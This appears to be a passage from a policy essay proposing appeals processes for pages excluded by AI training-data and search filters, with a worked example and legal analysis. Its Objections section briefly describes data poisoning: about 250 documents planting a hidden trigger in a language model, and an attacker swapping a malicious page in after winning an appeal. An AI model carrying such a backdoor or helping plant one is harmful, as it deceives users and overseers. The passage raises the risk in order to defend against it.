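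*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the reports of five dispute bodies. Eder, Russo and their colleagues work either for User Rights, one of the five, or for a company that sells moderation software. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, including many in which the platform sent no evidence. In cases with a substantive legal review, the figure was 72.1%.

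Complainants who won often saw no change in how the platform handled their content. User Rights found that TikTok ultimately handled content as it had recommended in almost 90% of cases and Meta's platforms in about 13%, including cases where User Rights had agreed with the platform. Complainants did better when the platform reconsidered early, after reading their explanation. This settled 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights, though the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another.

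Eder and colleagues report that some platforms struggle to track their own decisions from start to finish. An AI developer that discards removed text without logging it would have the same trouble, and ruling for the complainant by default would not recover the text. Developers should therefore be required to log removed text as a condition of running the filter. An outside reviewer could make binding decisions on whether a developer followed its own rule. If the reviewer recommends changing the rule, the developer could have 30 days to accept the recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing.

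### Remedies after training

If an author wins an appeal after the model has finished training, the developer can't simply add the page to it, but has five main options.

| Remedy | How soon | What it achieves | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the page to the retrieval index | Days | Users can get its content now | Works only when the model searches |
| Correct the exclusion record | Days | Warns others who use the filtered corpus | Changes no model |
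| Train further on added data | Weeks or months | Can fill a gap in a whole subject | May need a lot of data and disturb other abilities |
| Restore the page for the next run | Months | Puts right that one mistake | Almost no measurable effect on the model |
| Change the rule | The next run | Restores similar pages whose authors never complained | May let in more junk |

Changing the rule usually does the most good. Exempting mathematics from the letter-ratio rule, for example, would restore about 7.4 million pages along with the teacher's. Because the next run may be a long way off, and the people who promised a change may have left by then, the developer should add the new rule to the filter's code when it decides the appeal and tell the complainant which version contains it.

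O'Brien and colleagues' tests with abstracts suggest that retrieval is the best quick fix. Further training looks less promising for restoring lost knowledge, since their filtered models still lacked much of the missing biology after it. That is reassuring if the missing text concerns weapons, but a developer who removed most of a harmless subject by mistake may struggle to restore it cheaply. Adding text might work better for changing behaviour, as it did for Tice and colleagues.

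The developer may no longer have the excluded page. If it kept only a sample of what it removed, it would have to crawl the site again or ask the author for a copy. It should check for opt-outs at the same time, because an owner who was happy to be included two years ago may have changed their mind.

### Publication

Wikipedia's editors decide in public which sources articles may cite. Anyone can raise a source on a noticeboard. If editors disagree about it, they may hold a formal discussion, typically for about a month. Someone who took no part then weighs the arguments and writes up the result. A public list gives the ratings of frequently discussed sources, with a short explanation and links to past discussions. Editors decided in 2017 that they should generally not cite the *Daily Mail*, and have since reaffirmed that decision. They rate Fox News lower on politics and science than on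 other subjects.

An AI company could keep a list, similar to Wikipedia's ratings of sources, of the news sites it bars from its search index for unreliability. Each publisher could see the reason for its exclusion, and the company could restrict a site on one subject and keep its other coverage. Wikipedia's method wouldn't work for billions of pages, because each discussion of a source takes hours of volunteers' time. Wikipedia's editors also aren't a representative sample of readers, so a company that copied their ratings would need its own appeals process.

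The company should publish totals for complaints about pages and filters. Article 11 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation requires online marketplaces and similar services to publish the number and main types of complaints, the average time they took and the outcomes. An AI developer should also publish how many rules it changed and how many pages each change restored. User Rights also publishes anonymised decisions, which let later complainants see what kind of argument worked.

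### Which duties reach AI developers

For training data, almost all of these rules are only analogies. The DSA's statements of reasons, complaints and outside reviews cover content that people post on a platform, not pages that a crawler copied.

The law comes closer to covering exclusions from AI search. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reports that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, list the duties that now apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU: risk assessments, risk reduction measures, independent audits,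 access to data and transparency reports. An auditor could ask whether ChatGPT's search leaves out certain kinds of news site, but none of these duties entitles the owner of a single site to an answer about that site.

| Rule | What it offers | Training filters | AI search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA appeals | Reasons, complaints, outside review | No | Generally no |
| DSA duties for very large search engines | Risk assessments and audits | No | Yes, for ChatGPT's search |
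| Platform-to-Business, Article 5(4) | A look at a third party's notice | No | Probably, for sites that sell to consumers |
| EU data protection law | Correction or erasure of personal data | Yes, but not to restore a page | Yes, but not to restore a page |
| UK order on Google | A reply to challenges against penalties imposed by hand | No | Google only |

The Platform-to-Business Regulation defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". This seems to describe a chatbot with web search. A newspaper that sells subscriptions could use Article 5(4), but the teacher could use it only if the site also sold lessons.

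EU data protection law also gives people a right to contest automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Excluding a web page from a training corpus would rarely have such effects. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to accept copyright complaints, but these usually concern material the companies used. The teacher therefore seems to have no legal right in the EU to an answer about a training filter.

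### A complaint from start to finish

In this invented example, a nurse runs a sex-education site with 420 pages on puberty, contraception and consent. A developer uses a word list to remove any page that contains a listed word, giving the reason that the page is pornographic.

1. **Day 1.** The nurse enters the site's address in the look-up tool and learns that the word list removed 310 pages. The nurse complains about the pages and about the rule.
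2. **Day 9.** A reviewer reads 60 of the 310 pages, chosen at random. Of these, 58 are plainly educational, and two are comment threads where spammers posted explicit messages. A search of the rest finds seven more such threads.
3. **Day 20.** The company agrees to restore 277 pages. It refuses to restore the nine threads, and another 24 pages that are too short to pass a different rule. It also refuses to change the word list, which removed 3 million of ten billion pages, or 0.03%.
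4. **Day 25.** The nurse appeals to an independent reviewer about the rule, with support from a sexual-health charity.
5. **Day 45.** Software labels about 90,000 of the 3 million pages as health or education. Three people read a random 400 of these and find that 352 are not pornographic. That is 88%, give or take three points, or about 79,000 pages.
6. **Day 60.** The company tests a milder rule, which removes a page only if listed words make up more than 1% of its text.

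The milder rule would keep 320 of the 352 acceptable pages in the sample and 6 of the 48 pornographic ones. Across all the removed health pages, it would restore about 72,000 acceptable pages and about 1,350 pornographic ones. But the company also tests the rule on 1,070 of the 2.91 million other removed pages, and it would keep 11, all pornographic, or about 30,000 across that whole group. The independent reviewer recommends using the milder rule only for pages labelled as health or education, and the company agrees.

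A campaign group sends 600 identical emails saying that the site is unsuitable for children. The reviewer gives them no weight, because the stated ground for the exclusion is pornography. If the company wants to exclude material unsuitable for children, it has to write a separate rule, with its own record and audit.

The current model has already been released, and the next training run is five months away. The company adds the 277 pages to its search index that week, publishes the 88% figure in the exclusion record and puts the new rule into its code. After the next run, it asks both models 200 questions about sexual health. The old model gets 122 right and the new one 132. The five-point gain is within the margin of error of about nine points, and much else changed between the two models, so the company doesn't attribute the gain to the restored pages. The appeal was still right, because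 the pages never met the ground for removing them.

### Objections

Spammers and propagandists have more pages to restore and more patience than anyone else, so they could file thousands of appeals, learn from the replies and wear the reviewers down. Even a small number of bad pages can do harm. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in a language model. An attacker might win an appeal with a clean page and then replace it with a malicious one.

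The developer can prevent an owner from swapping in different text after review by restoring only the exact text that the reviewer read. It can also limit the number of appeals per owner and decide each case on the text, regardless of how many complaints it receives. It should be stricter about retrieval, where a single page can affect an answer the same day. These measures won't stop every attacker, but refusing to hear complaints wouldn't stop spammers from probing the filters, because they already do so by publishing pages and seeing what gets through.

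Hazardous text is a harder case because an attacker needs only one successful challenge, and a single page restored by mistake might help someone kill people. Even a refusal could confirm that a page contains something dangerous. The developer should keep the page out during the review, never restore it by default, have cleared specialists review it, and give the same brief reply to every unsuccessful complainant. It can still correct obvious mistakes, such as when O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed a Wikipedia article on a cancelled basketball tournament. If specialists can't agree on a page, it should stay out of training, and the developer could offer it to approved researchers through a restricted index.

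The staff time required is a serious objection if the company has to investigate every complaint separately. But if the 800,000 complaints in the earlier example concern 20 rules, the company could fully audit those rules in about 2,140 hours, at 107 hours each, and apply the results to all the pages involved. It could then individually investigate the complaints that don't fit the pattern. The Platform-to-Business Regulation exempts small companies from its complaints and mediation duties, and a lone researcher who releases a dataset deserves a similar exemption.

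Developers can also object that choosing data is like editing an anthology, in which nobody has a right to appear, and that models trained on different material give users more choice. In the United States, forcing a company to include a page might well violate its freedom of speech. These are good reasons not to let an outside body choose the data, but an appeal can be limited to checking whether an exclusion followed the grounds the company chose. Appeals Centre Europe similarly checks whether platforms followed their own policies. The Commission says that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms.

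If the developer in the example had openly excluded all sex education, the nurse would have lost the appeal about the pages, but users could have taken the exclusion into account when judging the model. A developer could try to escape review by adopting a ground as vague as "unsuitable for our purposes", because nobody could prove that a page doesn't meet it. The independent reviewer should be able to reject a ground that two people can't apply to the same page with similar results. Dominant search companies have less claim to an editor's freedom, because a publisher that disappears from their results can't easily reach its readers elsewhere.

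### Signs of a sham process

A few figures and documents are usually enough to tell whether an appeal process works:

- The company reports how many complaints it received but not how many it upheld.
- It restores single pages, especially after press coverage, and never changes a rule.
- It often tells the independent reviewer that it can't find the removed text or the log.
- It loses appeals and doesn't carry out the decisions.
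- Its replies would fit any page, and don't name the rule or the ground.
- It asks authors for scores or duplicate records that only it has.
- The person who wrote the rule decides the appeals against it.
- It changes the stated ground after a complaint arrives.
- Its deadline for replying falls after the next training run has begun.

A low reversal rate can mean either that the filter makes few mistakes or that the review process rejects valid complaints. An outsider can tell which by reading a random sample of the rejected complaints alongside the pages they concern.
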